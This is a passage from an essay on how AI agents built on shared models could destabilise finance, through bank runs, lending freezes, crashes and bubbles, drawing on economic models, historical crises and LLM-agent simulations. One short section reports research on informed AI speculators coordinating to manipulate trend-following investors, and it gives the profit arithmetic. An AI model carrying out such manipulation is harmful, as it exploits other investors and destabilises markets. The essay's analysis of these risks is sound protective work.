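When agents copy one another, a small change in how each one behaves can greatly change what the group does. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse how this affects the worst outcomes in a large population of agents built on one model. They prove that deference to peers raises both the average harm and the risk floor that the shared model creates.

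In a simplified model, each agent takes a harmful action with a probability equal to 2% plus d times the share of all agents who take it, where d measures deference. If the share is x, then x = 0.02 + dx, so x = 0.02/(1 − d). The share is 2% with no deference, 4% with d = 0.5, and 20% with d = 0.9. If a shared error raises the initial 2%, the share rises by 1/(1 − d) times as much.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider what happens if deference rises under stress. In the simplified version, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the share of agents doing harm from 4% to 20%, even though nobody has received bad news about the matter at hand. The agents would fail together, and measurements from calm days would not reveal the danger.

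Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has tested whether deference rises under stress, and that the numbers in their paper are illustrative. The idea is plausible if stress makes an agent's own evidence less clear, because the models in the music experiment seemed to rely on the counts when their own evidence was unclear. Higher stakes alone did not have this effect in Hansen and Lee's market, where the models still hardly ever followed the crowd after the value of the experiment's currency was raised to a million pounds per unit. But those agents had a clear signal throughout and faced no deadline or mounting losses, so the result doesn't settle whether stress increases deference.

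## Bank runs and lending freezes

Everyone who withdraws early from a bank leaves less for the other depositors, so even someone who knows that the bank is sound can have good reason to join the queue. By contrast, the crowd may mislead a farmer who copies her neighbour's choice of wheat, but her harvest does not depend on how many others do the same.

### One bank, two outcomes

The standard model of bank runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig (1983), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Diamond (2007) illustrates it with small numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people each have $1 to invest. The only investment returns $2 after two years, or $1 if they cash it in after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

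A bank can share this risk among them. It invests the $100 and offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. If 25 people withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 people $1.81 each. The average payout is $1.68, compared with $1.75 if everyone had invested alone, but people who dislike risk prefer the bank's offer because those who need cash early also earn a return.

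The bank cannot tell who really needs the money, so it has to pay anyone who asks. The payout for waiting therefore depends on how many people withdraw.

| Withdrawals after one year | Payout for withdrawing | Payout for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 until the money runs out | nothing |

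If only those who need cash withdraw, anyone else who withdrew would get 53 cents less than by waiting. If everyone withdraws, a depositor who waits gets nothing, while one who joins the queue has a 78% chance of full payment. Both situations are Nash equilibria. Depositors receive a total of $168 in the first and $100 in the second, although the bank and its investments are the same.

Small worries do not cause a run in this model. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still does better by waiting, and withdrawing pays better only if she expects more than 56. Diamond concludes that starting a run takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story could start one even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect other readers to act on it. For the same reason, he suggests that a bank is safer if its depositors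 do not share a source of information. A thousand copies of one assistant reading the same news feed would share one.

Suppose the 75 people who can wait each have a 10% chance of withdrawing in a nervous week, so that about 32 people withdraw in total and the bank is safe. Quantilizers with q = 0.1 then replace those 75 people. If they forecast fewer than 56 withdrawals, they rank withdrawing last and never do it, which makes the bank safer than it was with people. If they forecast more, they rank withdrawing first and always do it. Copies that share a forecast would therefore produce either 25 withdrawals or 100. A supervisor might see them outperform people for years before the forecast first rose above the threshold.

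### A single tipping point

The model does not predict which of the two outcomes will occur. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) shows how to remove this ambiguity in a model where speculators bet against a currency that a government is trying to hold at a fixed rate. If the economy is very weak, the government gives up even if nobody attacks. If the economy is very strong, an attack would not cover its trading costs. In between, an attack succeeds if enough speculators join it, so each wants to do what the others do.

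Morris and Shin then assumed that each speculator sees the state of the economy with a small private error. A speculator who sees a hopeless economy attacks regardless of what the others do. One who sees a slightly better economy knows that many others probably saw a hopeless one and will attack, so she attacks too, and so on for speculators with slightly better news than hers. Similarly, a speculator who sees a very strong economy never attacks, which leads those who see a slightly weaker one to hold back too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single state of the economy, below which there is always an attack and above which there never is.

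Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, obtained the same result for banks. They needed a new proof because withdrawals are strategic complements only until the bank runs out of money. After that, more people trying to withdraw just lowers each person's chance of being paid.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the tipping point comes from. Each depositor can take $1 now or wait for $1.25, which she receives only if the bank survives. The bank's strength is the share of depositors it can pay early and still survive, and each depositor has a slightly different estimate of it. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the tipping point can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so she considers every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the tipping point is at strength s, she thinks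 the bank survives with probability s. She is indifferent between withdrawing and waiting when 1.25 × s = 1, so s is 0.8.

In this example, a bank that could survive 70% of its depositors leaving still suffers a run, although everyone would have been better off waiting. Goldstein and Pauzner stress that weak finances determine when a run happens, but the run is still a panic. They also found that a bank becomes more vulnerable when it promises more to those who withdraw early. In the example, cutting the reward for waiting from $1.25 to $1.10 has a similar effect, raising the tipping point from 0.8 to 0.91.

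The single tipping point depends on people having slightly different information. If every depositor has the same estimate and knows it, a depositor at the tipping point no longer has to guess what the others saw, and either a run or no run becomes possible again. This is a reason to expect copies of one assistant to be less predictable than people, even if each copy reasons perfectly. Morris and Shin similarly observe that how public speculators' information is matters more than how much of it they have.

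*Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extended the result to a broader class of probability distributions, so it does not depend on one convenient distribution. But to locate an actual bank's tipping point, an analyst must know what each depositor hears, how accurate it is, and what is common knowledge among depositors. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably measure these things, especially when the run itself generates much of the news, and that small errors in them can change the answer.

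Their own attempt to apply the theory to Silicon Valley Bank suggests that it is easy to misapply. They calculate that depositors who see a score below 0.251 should withdraw, and they give the bank a score of 0.93. They conclude that over 99% of depositors would withdraw, but under their rule almost none would.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held about $173 billion in deposits, and 94% of it was above the limit for government insurance. On 9 March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, and regulators closed the bank the next day. First Republic, where about 68% of deposits were uninsured, received $30 billion in emergency deposits from other banks but failed on 1 May.

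The trouble spread well beyond these two. Rajan and Ruaño report that Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used detailed payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows. These banks tended to have weak finances, and a few large depositors accounted for most of the outflows. A run can therefore happen when only a few depositors leave, if they hold enough of the money.

Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins argue that Twitter posts fuelled the run on Silicon Valley Bank, and they found that other banks with more exposure to such posts also suffered more. A few accounts produced most of the retweets. However, people may have posted more about banks that were already in trouble, and Rajan and Ruaño interpret the evidence to mean that communication amplifies a weakness rather than creating it.

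Older runs support that reading. *Bank Run Exposure in a Paycheck-to-Paycheck Economy with Loss-Averse Depositors* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) describes work by Correia and colleagues, who searched historical newspapers and found more than 3,000 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Many of these banks survived. Weak banks tended to fail, while strong ones survived with loans, help from other banks, public reassurance or a temporary halt to withdrawals. In Diamond's example a full run always ruins the bank, so the model probably exaggerates the danger to sound banks. But most of these remedies take time to arrange, and Silicon Valley Bank had only about a day to arrange them.

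### Model depositors who read one another's posts

Rajan and Ruaño simulated the 2023 bank runs with three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Each bank had 50 depositors run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, a depositor saw the bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and posts from other depositors, then decided whether to withdraw and what to post. They based the network linking depositors on Twitter data from March 2023 and scripted part of the decline of the bank modelled on Silicon Valley Bank.

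In the main run, 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew. It makes sense that uninsured depositors withdrew more often, since they have more to lose, but the exact figures deserve little weight. They come from a single run and are hard to reconcile with its other results. The bank modelled on Silicon Valley Bank lost only 30% of its deposits, although 93% of its depositors were uninsured. The published prompt also reminds uninsured depositors, in capital letters, that they are uninsured, and tells them they are more likely to withdraw if their neighbours are worried.

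The researchers also varied the spillover rate, which sets how strongly bad news about the first bank affects depositors at the second. They report a tipping point near 0.10, below which First Republic usually survived and above which it usually failed. The tipping point was in the same place when depositors followed a simple formula instead of a language model, so it seems to come from the network and the banks' finances. It is unclear how sharp the tipping point is, because First Republic failed in only 35–55% of runs at a rate of 0.15. At 0.30, it failed in 80–100% of runs under most settings.

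The links between banks did far more damage together than separately, and this finding is better supported. The table gives First Republic's failure rate over 20 runs for each combination of links.

| Links switched on | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News spillover only | 5% |
| Social network only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social network | 65% |
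| All three | 85% |

To check that the model depositors behaved like people, Rajan and Ruaño gave the same model the decisions from an earlier laboratory experiment. Participants chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the participants, the model chose the safer bank more often as the fragile one became more vulnerable, and withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than theirs, and giving it worked examples made the match worse. The test covered only first-round decisions in one experiment, without any posts to read. It supports using the model to predict the direction of people's responses, but not how many of them would act at once.

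### Fifteen copies, one bank

Copies of a model tend to do well in games that reward matching, so they might all leave their money in the bank. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested this in FRAIL, a set of simulated financial systems, with seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and one model each from the GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. Every participant in a run was a copy of the same model, though the prompts did not mention this.

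In the bank-run setting, 15 depositors had 15 units in a bank for 12 rounds. Depositors who withdrew got back exactly what they had put in, and those who stayed to the end got 11.4% more if the bank survived. The bank had little cash and lost 15% of the face value of any long-term assets it sold early. These proportions almost exactly match those Rajan and Ruaño calculated for Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors could not communicate and saw only the bank's finances and total withdrawals from the previous round.

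No depositor needed cash, so everyone would have done best if they had all left their money in the bank. The bank could pay out 8.48 units, more than half its deposits, before it became insolvent, but it still failed in 77% of the trials. It failed in all five trials with each of four of the seven models, and survived every trial with the DeepSeek model.

Part of this may come from how the agents reported their decisions. Each gave a probability of withdrawing, and a program used a random draw to decide whether it withdrew. An agent that answers 7% in every round probably sees itself as staying, but over 12 rounds it has a 58% chance of leaving. Fifteen such agents would withdraw 8.7 units on average, enough to make the bank fail without any panic. There was also real alarm, as shown by the average probability among depositors without any agreement, which climbed towards 53%. The prompt encouraged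 this a little with a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk.

Fu and colleagues chose parameters that made both survival and failure possible, so 77% is not a forecast for real banks. But the bank did not have to be finely balanced to fail. With more cash and better returns, it could have paid out about 11.5 of its 15 units, and it still failed in 17 of 20 runs with four of the models. The experiment had no human depositors, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. It also had no groups that mixed models, which would have helped separate the effect of the models' sameness from the effect of their caution.

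### When lenders refuse to renew

Runs can also happen to ordinary companies. Diamond and Dybvig noted that a firm with many short-term loans depends on its lenders to keep renewing them. If one lender expects the others to refuse, its best choice may be to refuse too, even if the firm could eventually repay everyone.

In the second FRAIL setting, a borrower had eight creditors, whose loans came due two at a time in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor could demand repayment or renew for one more round at 2% interest. The borrower's assets were worth enough to repay everyone, but none paid out until round 4, and selling them early raised only 70% of their value. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs, and 26 of the 29 defaults came before round 4.

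Under the study's parameters, the borrower becomes insolvent once any two creditors have demanded repayment before round 4. For example, if both creditors in the first pair do so, they are owed 2.04 units. The borrower has 0.20 in cash and must sell assets worth 2.63 to raise the rest. That leaves it with 6.87 to cover debts that will reach 6.89. Four creditors have a chance to demand repayment by round 3, so the borrower will default if just two of them are cautious enough to do so.

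A model's results in one setting also poorly predicted its results in the other. The DeepSeek model saved the bank in all five runs but lost the borrower in all five. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the bank every time but saved the borrower in three of five runs. These rates are rough, with only five runs each, but DeepSeek's reversal is too large to plausibly be chance.

In the third setting, 15 backers could pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges to launch, and 77% of runs succeeded. Each backer wanted others to join, as in the bank, but the project refunded all pledges if it did not launch. One backer's hesitation therefore did not cost anyone else money, and the group had nine rounds to try again.

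### Promising to stay

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make promises that the simulation enforced. In one version, the bank, borrower or founder offered to pay participants who committed, but only if the venture succeeded. In another, the bank, borrower or founder asked for commitments without offering payment, and participants could leave after giving one round's notice. In the third, participants formed a coalition. Members of the depositors' coalition could not withdraw their money, could see how much the group had committed, and had to wait three rounds to leave the coalition. The table gives the share of simulation runs that failed, based on 35 runs for each figure.

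| Setting | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, requested | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Loan renewal | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payment was less effective than coalitions in the first two settings. The bank had to count the promised money as debt, which brought it closer to insolvency, so it made few offers. Paid commitments covered 8.9 units on average, compared with 11.9 for coalitions.

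Coalition results differed sharply between models, which the average doesn't show. Five models saved the bank in all 25 of their runs, while the two GPT models saved it in one run out of ten. GPT-5.6 Terra did no better with a coalition available than without one. A safeguard that agents must choose to use may therefore do nothing for some of them, and if most depositors used one such model, the whole bank would be unprotected.

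The bank survived more often when participants committed money early. It survived in 82% of the experimental runs in which they had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% of those in which they had committed at most 10%. The low-commitment group includes all the runs in which commitments were impossible, which exaggerates the difference. Without those runs, the survival rate still rose from 58% at the lowest level of early commitment to 91% at the highest.

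Fu and colleagues attribute this to confidence: agents see that others have committed and feel safer staying. Much of the effect in the bank has a simpler explanation. The bank fails only after losing 8.48 of its 15 units, so it is safe from a run once depositors have locked up the other 6.52 (about 43%), as long as they do not leave and the bank has not promised them extra payments. Coalitions had locked up an average of 6.35 units by the end of the first round. Confidence may also have helped, since depositors outside the coalition reported withdrawal probabilities of only about 20%, but they also saw the bank losing less money.

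### Why deposit insurance works

A 28-cent charge on each early withdrawal would stop the run in Diamond's example. A person who withdrew after one year would receive $1, which is what the bank gets for cashing in $1 of its investments. Anyone who waited would receive $2 no matter how many others withdrew, so nobody would have a reason to run. But the 25 people who need cash would also receive $1, the same as if they had never used the bank. Diamond and Dybvig showed that, in their model, any simple deposit contract that rules out runs also removes the benefit of having a bank.

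Deposit insurance changes the payoff for waiting without changing the price of a withdrawal. The government guarantees $1.28 after one year and $1.81 after two, whatever anyone else does. In the table of payouts at the start of this section, every figure in the last column becomes $1.81. The 75 people who can wait have no reason to withdraw, even if they expect everybody else to. Only the other 25 withdraw, and the bank pays them from its own money, so the government never has to pay.

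The promise works only if depositors believe it. If all 100 did withdraw, the bank would owe $128 and have $100, so someone would have to provide the other $28. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government is well placed to do this because it can raise taxes afterward, whereas a private insurer would need to hold large reserves. A central bank that lends to troubled banks can provide similar protection, but if it is free to refuse, doubts about whether it will lend can start a run.

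A bank can also prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals. In Diamond's example, any limit from 25 to 56 works, because those who wait always receive more than $1.28. In practice, though, the number of people who need cash varies. If 60 people need it one year, a bank with a limit of 56 turns four of them away.

Insurance suits identical agents because it does not require them to behave differently from one another. If a thousand copies each compare $1.28 for withdrawing now with a guaranteed $1.81 for waiting, they will all wait. Insurance also makes optimization helpful, since a quantilizer that does not need cash would rank withdrawing last and discard the panicked withdrawals in the human distribution. An exact imitator would benefit less because it would still withdraw as often as people do. Agents must also understand the guarantee and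 act on it, and they may not. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, about a third of the insured depositors withdrew anyway.

In the United States, the guarantee covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so it did little to reassure the companies that kept millions at Silicon Valley Bank. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* also points out that patient depositors can encourage a bank to take excessive risks, because the bank knows that a risky investment will not set off a run. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected that governments would have to regulate the banks they insure.

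## Crashes from identical trading rules

Shareholders have no equivalent of deposit insurance, which works because a government can promise depositors a fixed sum. An investor who sells shares gets whatever the next buyer will pay, and her sale leaves the price slightly lower for everyone else. If other investors have a rule to sell when the price falls, her sale can trigger theirs.

### The arithmetic of the loop

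Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1 point, and some investors use software that sells when the price falls. For every point of decline, each program sells enough to lower the price by another 0.01 points. With 50 such programs, the first 1-point drop triggers sales that lower the price by another half point. That drop triggers more sales, which lower the price by a quarter point, then an eighth, and so on. The total decline approaches 2 points.

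With n programs, each point of decline causes a further 0.01n points of decline, a ratio called the loop gain. A 1-point shock therefore becomes a total decline of 1/(1 − 0.01n) points.

| Programs | Total decline (points) | Extra decline if one more program joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 99 | 100 | no finite limit |
| 100 | no finite limit | – |

With 100 programs, each point of decline causes another full point, so nothing in the model stops the fall. Real prices can't fall below zero, and they usually stop falling much earlier because bargain hunters start buying or the exchange halts trading. Even so, the harm is strongly superadditive. A tester who ran one program would measure 0.01 points of extra decline and predict 0.9 points for 90 programs, but 90 programs running together cause 9 points.

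Suppose that after a fall in price, 10 out of 100 human investors sell, 8 buy and 82 do nothing. For each point of decline, each sale lowers the price by 0.01 points and each purchase raises it by the same amount. The loop gain is then 0.02, meaning that each point of decline causes a further decline of 0.02 points, so a 1-point shock grows to about 1.02 points. If all 100 investors are instead quantilizers that rank selling first and buying last, about half of them sell and none buy at q = 0.2, and the shock grows to about 2 points. At q = 0.1 they all sell, and the decline has no finite limit.

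### A sensible rule for one investor

Investors may sell after a fall to keep their savings above a minimum. Consider a pensioner with $100,000 who cannot afford to end up with less than $80,000. Her rule is to hold shares worth three times whatever she has above $80,000, so she starts with $60,000 in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, she has $94,000 left, including $54,000 in shares. She is now only $14,000 above her minimum, so her rule is to hold $42,000 in shares, and she sells $12,000 worth.

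The rule protects her well as long as she can sell at the current price. She would end up below $80,000 only if shares lost more than a third of their value before she could trade. An adviser would consider her plan cautious and sensible, and her $12,000 sale would have no noticeable effect on the market. But if investors with $60 billion in shares all followed this rule, they would have to sell $12 billion worth after a 10% fall.

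### October 1987

These were roughly the amounts involved in the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6% in a day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), in what is often called the Brady report, found that institutions had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model set how much to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after the market fell 10%.

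Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because this was faster and cheaper than selling shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the decline into the stock market. The strategy had also helped push share prices up beforehand, since pension funds felt safe holding more shares if they could sell quickly.

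The decline started on Wednesday 14 October with news of a worse trade deficit than investors expected and a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $530 million of shares that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market was down 10% and, according to their models, they needed to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

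On Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures worth another $2.8 billion. The task force concluded that an "illusion of liquidity" had led investors to adopt strategies that needed far more buyers than the market could supply. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a stories.finance article by someone who worked on the investigation, similarly blames the strategy's inventors and their imitators for selling it to too many investors.

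The strength of the loop is uncertain. With $60 billion insured, a 1% fall in prices required about $1.2 billion of sales. The loop gain would have reached 1 if sales of that size lowered prices by another 1%, but nobody can tell from the record whether they did, because other investors were selling too. A few mutual funds sold about $900 million of shares in large blocks on Monday, and some trading firms sold because they expected the insurers to sell.

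The causes are also disputed. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, attributed the crash to macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors. London shares were already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Part of that fall was a delayed reaction, since a storm had closed the London market on Friday, and some American fund managers were selling there to get ahead of New York. The Brady report makes a good case that portfolio insurance worsened the crash, but it does not establish by how much.

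### August 2007

Investors can also hurt one another by holding the same shares, even if each uses its own model. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models favoured and sold others short, meaning they borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. When the whole market moved, gains on one group of shares therefore largely offset losses on the other.

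*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. It would have had to sell the shares it held and buy back those it had sold short. Any fund with similar positions would then lose money on both its holdings and its short positions, and might have to close some of its positions too, causing further losses for the others.

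In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records and simulated portfolios to work out when the selling happened. They found one episode from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and another from the market opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They argue that from 8 August some of the traders who normally smooth out prices also withdrew their money, which would have made each sale more damaging.

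Khandani and Lo call these conclusions conjectures. They inferred the funds' behaviour largely from simulated portfolios, so the sequence of forced sales is plausible but unconfirmed.

### 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" of 2010 involved one very large seller and a feedback loop that ran through trading volume as well as price. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report by two American regulators, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

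High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. As volume rose, the fund's program sent more sell orders, CNNMoney (2010) reported. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

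By 2:45 p.m., orders to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. A five-second trading halt then steadied the futures price, but many individual shares kept falling. Small investors had placed orders to sell automatically if a price dropped below a set level, and these sales lowered prices further. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

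Limiting sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume keeps a single seller from swamping the market. But if twelve sellers each aimed for 9%, they would together try to sell 108% of that volume. As long as they found buyers, both total volume and their sales would grow every minute.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a 75,000-contract sale. As prices fell, their trades were statistically related to price changes in much the same way as on the previous days. A supervisor looking for unusual behaviour in these programs would have found little, although they did sell about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the halt.

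CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, defended the fund's sale as legitimate hedging and said its own markets had worked properly. According to its statement, as quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The second figure is weak evidence that the sale was harmless, because the program was set to sell about that share whatever the volume. Other researchers cited by Kirilenko and colleagues point to abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, or to a breakdown in the link between futures and a fund that tracks the same index.

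### AI advisers with the same risk rules

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI advisers manage part of the money. The agents follow fixed rules rather than using language models, and AI advisers have not yet done enough real trading to test the results against.

The simulated market has 20 large American companies, whose returns are based on real returns from 1990 to 2022. Every day, each client's agent forms a view of the companies, runs an automatic risk check and trades immediately. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when prices become volatile. About a third sell half their shares once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

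Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers the agents are equivalent to. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and Kohli took the correlation between different providers' models from the risk floor that Ross and colleagues measured. On these assumptions, the average correlation between two clients' agents is about 0.49, so the agents of a large number of clients are equivalent to about two independent decision-makers (1/0.49). Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

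In the simulation, this sameness did not cause crashes. Kohli measured the tail loss, which is the agent-caused market decline exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods. Greater concentration among providers did not increase it. An agent that prefers one company usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly moved money between companies. Market-wide selling came from the risk checks, which reacted to the same volatility at the same time.

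Speed also mattered. Kohli compared the AI advisers with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI advisers, depending on their market share. The estimates are imprecise. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79.

Kohli then tested several changes on the same simulated clients and market histories.

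| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | none (±5%) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

The combination cut tail losses by 59–70% in 14 variations of the model, at no measurable cost to clients. Among single changes, varied settings worked best for rules that react to volatility, and slower trading for rules that react to losses.

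The finding about providers depends on the simulation's design, which gives every agent the same kinds of risk check whichever provider it uses. Adding providers therefore could not have made the checks more varied. If language models decided when to leave the market, one dominant provider could synchronize those sales as well. Concentration did matter when Kohli gave one provider's agents false bad news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the clients, and by 0.19% when it served 10%.

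Kohli also gives a reason to doubt that the simple loop describes real markets. As the agents' share of the market rose from 1% to 15%, the tail loss grew only from 0.62% to 2.16%. Simulated prices fall roughly with the square root of the agents' net sales, so four times the selling lowers them only twice as far. The loop gain therefore shrinks as sales build up, and the cascade dies out. But in the earlier example with 90 programs, each added program did more harm than the one before.

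Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether other traders keep buying. In one test, Kohli assumed these traders pulled back sharply under stress, so sales could move prices up to three times as far. One of three simulated markets then collapsed without limit, but none did when the agents used the combined changes. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely a collapse is, but the result fits accounts of 2007 and 2010, in which buyers withdrew.

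Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 crash, which was actually a fall of 39.7%, by about 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back as volatility eased. Ordinary statistics would give little warning of these effects, since annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. An index based on the agents' total trading gave much better warning. It explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses across simulated markets, while the concentration of providers explained none.

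### Bubbles among language models

The loop also works upwards, when rising prices lead traders to expect further rises. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in an experiment that had produced price bubbles with human participants. In each market, six agents forecast the price of one asset over 50 periods, and the average of their forecasts for the next period sets the current price:

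price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset's dividends are worth. Raising every forecast by 1 raises the price by only 0.95, so if agents expect the last price to continue, the price slowly drifts back to 60. If they all forecast 10% more than the last price, a price of 100 rises to about 108 and then 116.

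Agents earned more for accurate forecasts, and nothing if they were wrong by 7 or more. If the price has reached 300, an agent that sticks to a forecast of 60 earns nothing, even though it valued the asset correctly. It earns more by predicting the bubble, which helps keep the bubble going.

When all six agents used the same model, the results ranged from steady prices near 60, which some frontier models produced, to bubbles like those in the human experiment. Mixed groups were less predictable, and the same mix could produce stable prices in one run and a bubble in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when most agents used models that did not produce them in single-model groups. Advanced models began to follow trends when the other agents did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

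Six copies of a stable model can do better than a mixed group, so variety does not always protect a market. Imitating people does not protect it either, because people produced bubbles in the same experiment. Some evidence suggests that language models chase trends more than people do. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. But the experiment by Saxena and colleagues had only six forecasters and no outside news, so it cannot show how often bubbles would form in a real market.

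### Profiting from trend-followers

Investors who follow a known rule are easy to exploit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

The loop from the start of this section shows why this could be profitable. Suppose its 50 programs also buy when the price rises. A speculator buys enough shares to raise the price by 1 point, paying an average of half a point above the starting price. The programs' purchases then raise the price to 2 points above the start. If she sells before the programs can react to her sales, those sales push the price down to 1 point above the start. She receives an average of 1.5 points above the start and so makes a profit of 1 point per share.

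Human traders did something similar in 1987. The task force found that some trading firms understood the portfolio insurers' strategies and could see that the insurers were falling behind on their sales. These firms could sell first and buy back later at lower prices. On the Thursday before the crash, seven of them sold just over $800 million of shares. This lowered prices, which required the insurers to sell even more.

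The speculator's profit from this grows quickly with the number of investors who follow the same rule. With 90 programs instead of 50, her purchase would raise the price by 10 points, and she would make 9 points per share.

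## Cost functions that depend on what others do

An exchange that wanted to charge automatic selling programs accurately for the declines they cause would have to base each program's charge on how many others were already running. In the simple feedback loop, the first program adds 0.01 points to a 1-point fall in price, and the ninety-first adds 1.11.

A charge on an action that varies with what everyone else is doing works when harm grows smoothly with the number of agents acting the same way. It can lead selfish agents to the best joint outcome, while a fixed charge can do so only while conditions stay as they were when someone calculated it. Varying charges work less well when harm has a tipping point. Once far more depositors are withdrawing than a bank can pay, one withdrawal more or less changes nothing, so a charge for the harm that each withdrawal adds is zero even as the bank fails.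 To capture that harm, a designer has to put the cost on the rule that the agents share.

### Pigou's toll

The economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to point out, in 1920, that selfish drivers use roads inefficiently, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). In his example, two roads lead to the same place. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone chooses it and every trip takes an hour.

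If a share x of the drivers used the narrow road and the rest used the wide one, the average trip would take

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is lowest at x = ½, where the average is ¾ of an hour. Half the drivers would still need an hour, and the other half would need 30 minutes. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give the ratio of the selfish outcome to the best one, 4/3, as the example's "price of anarchy".

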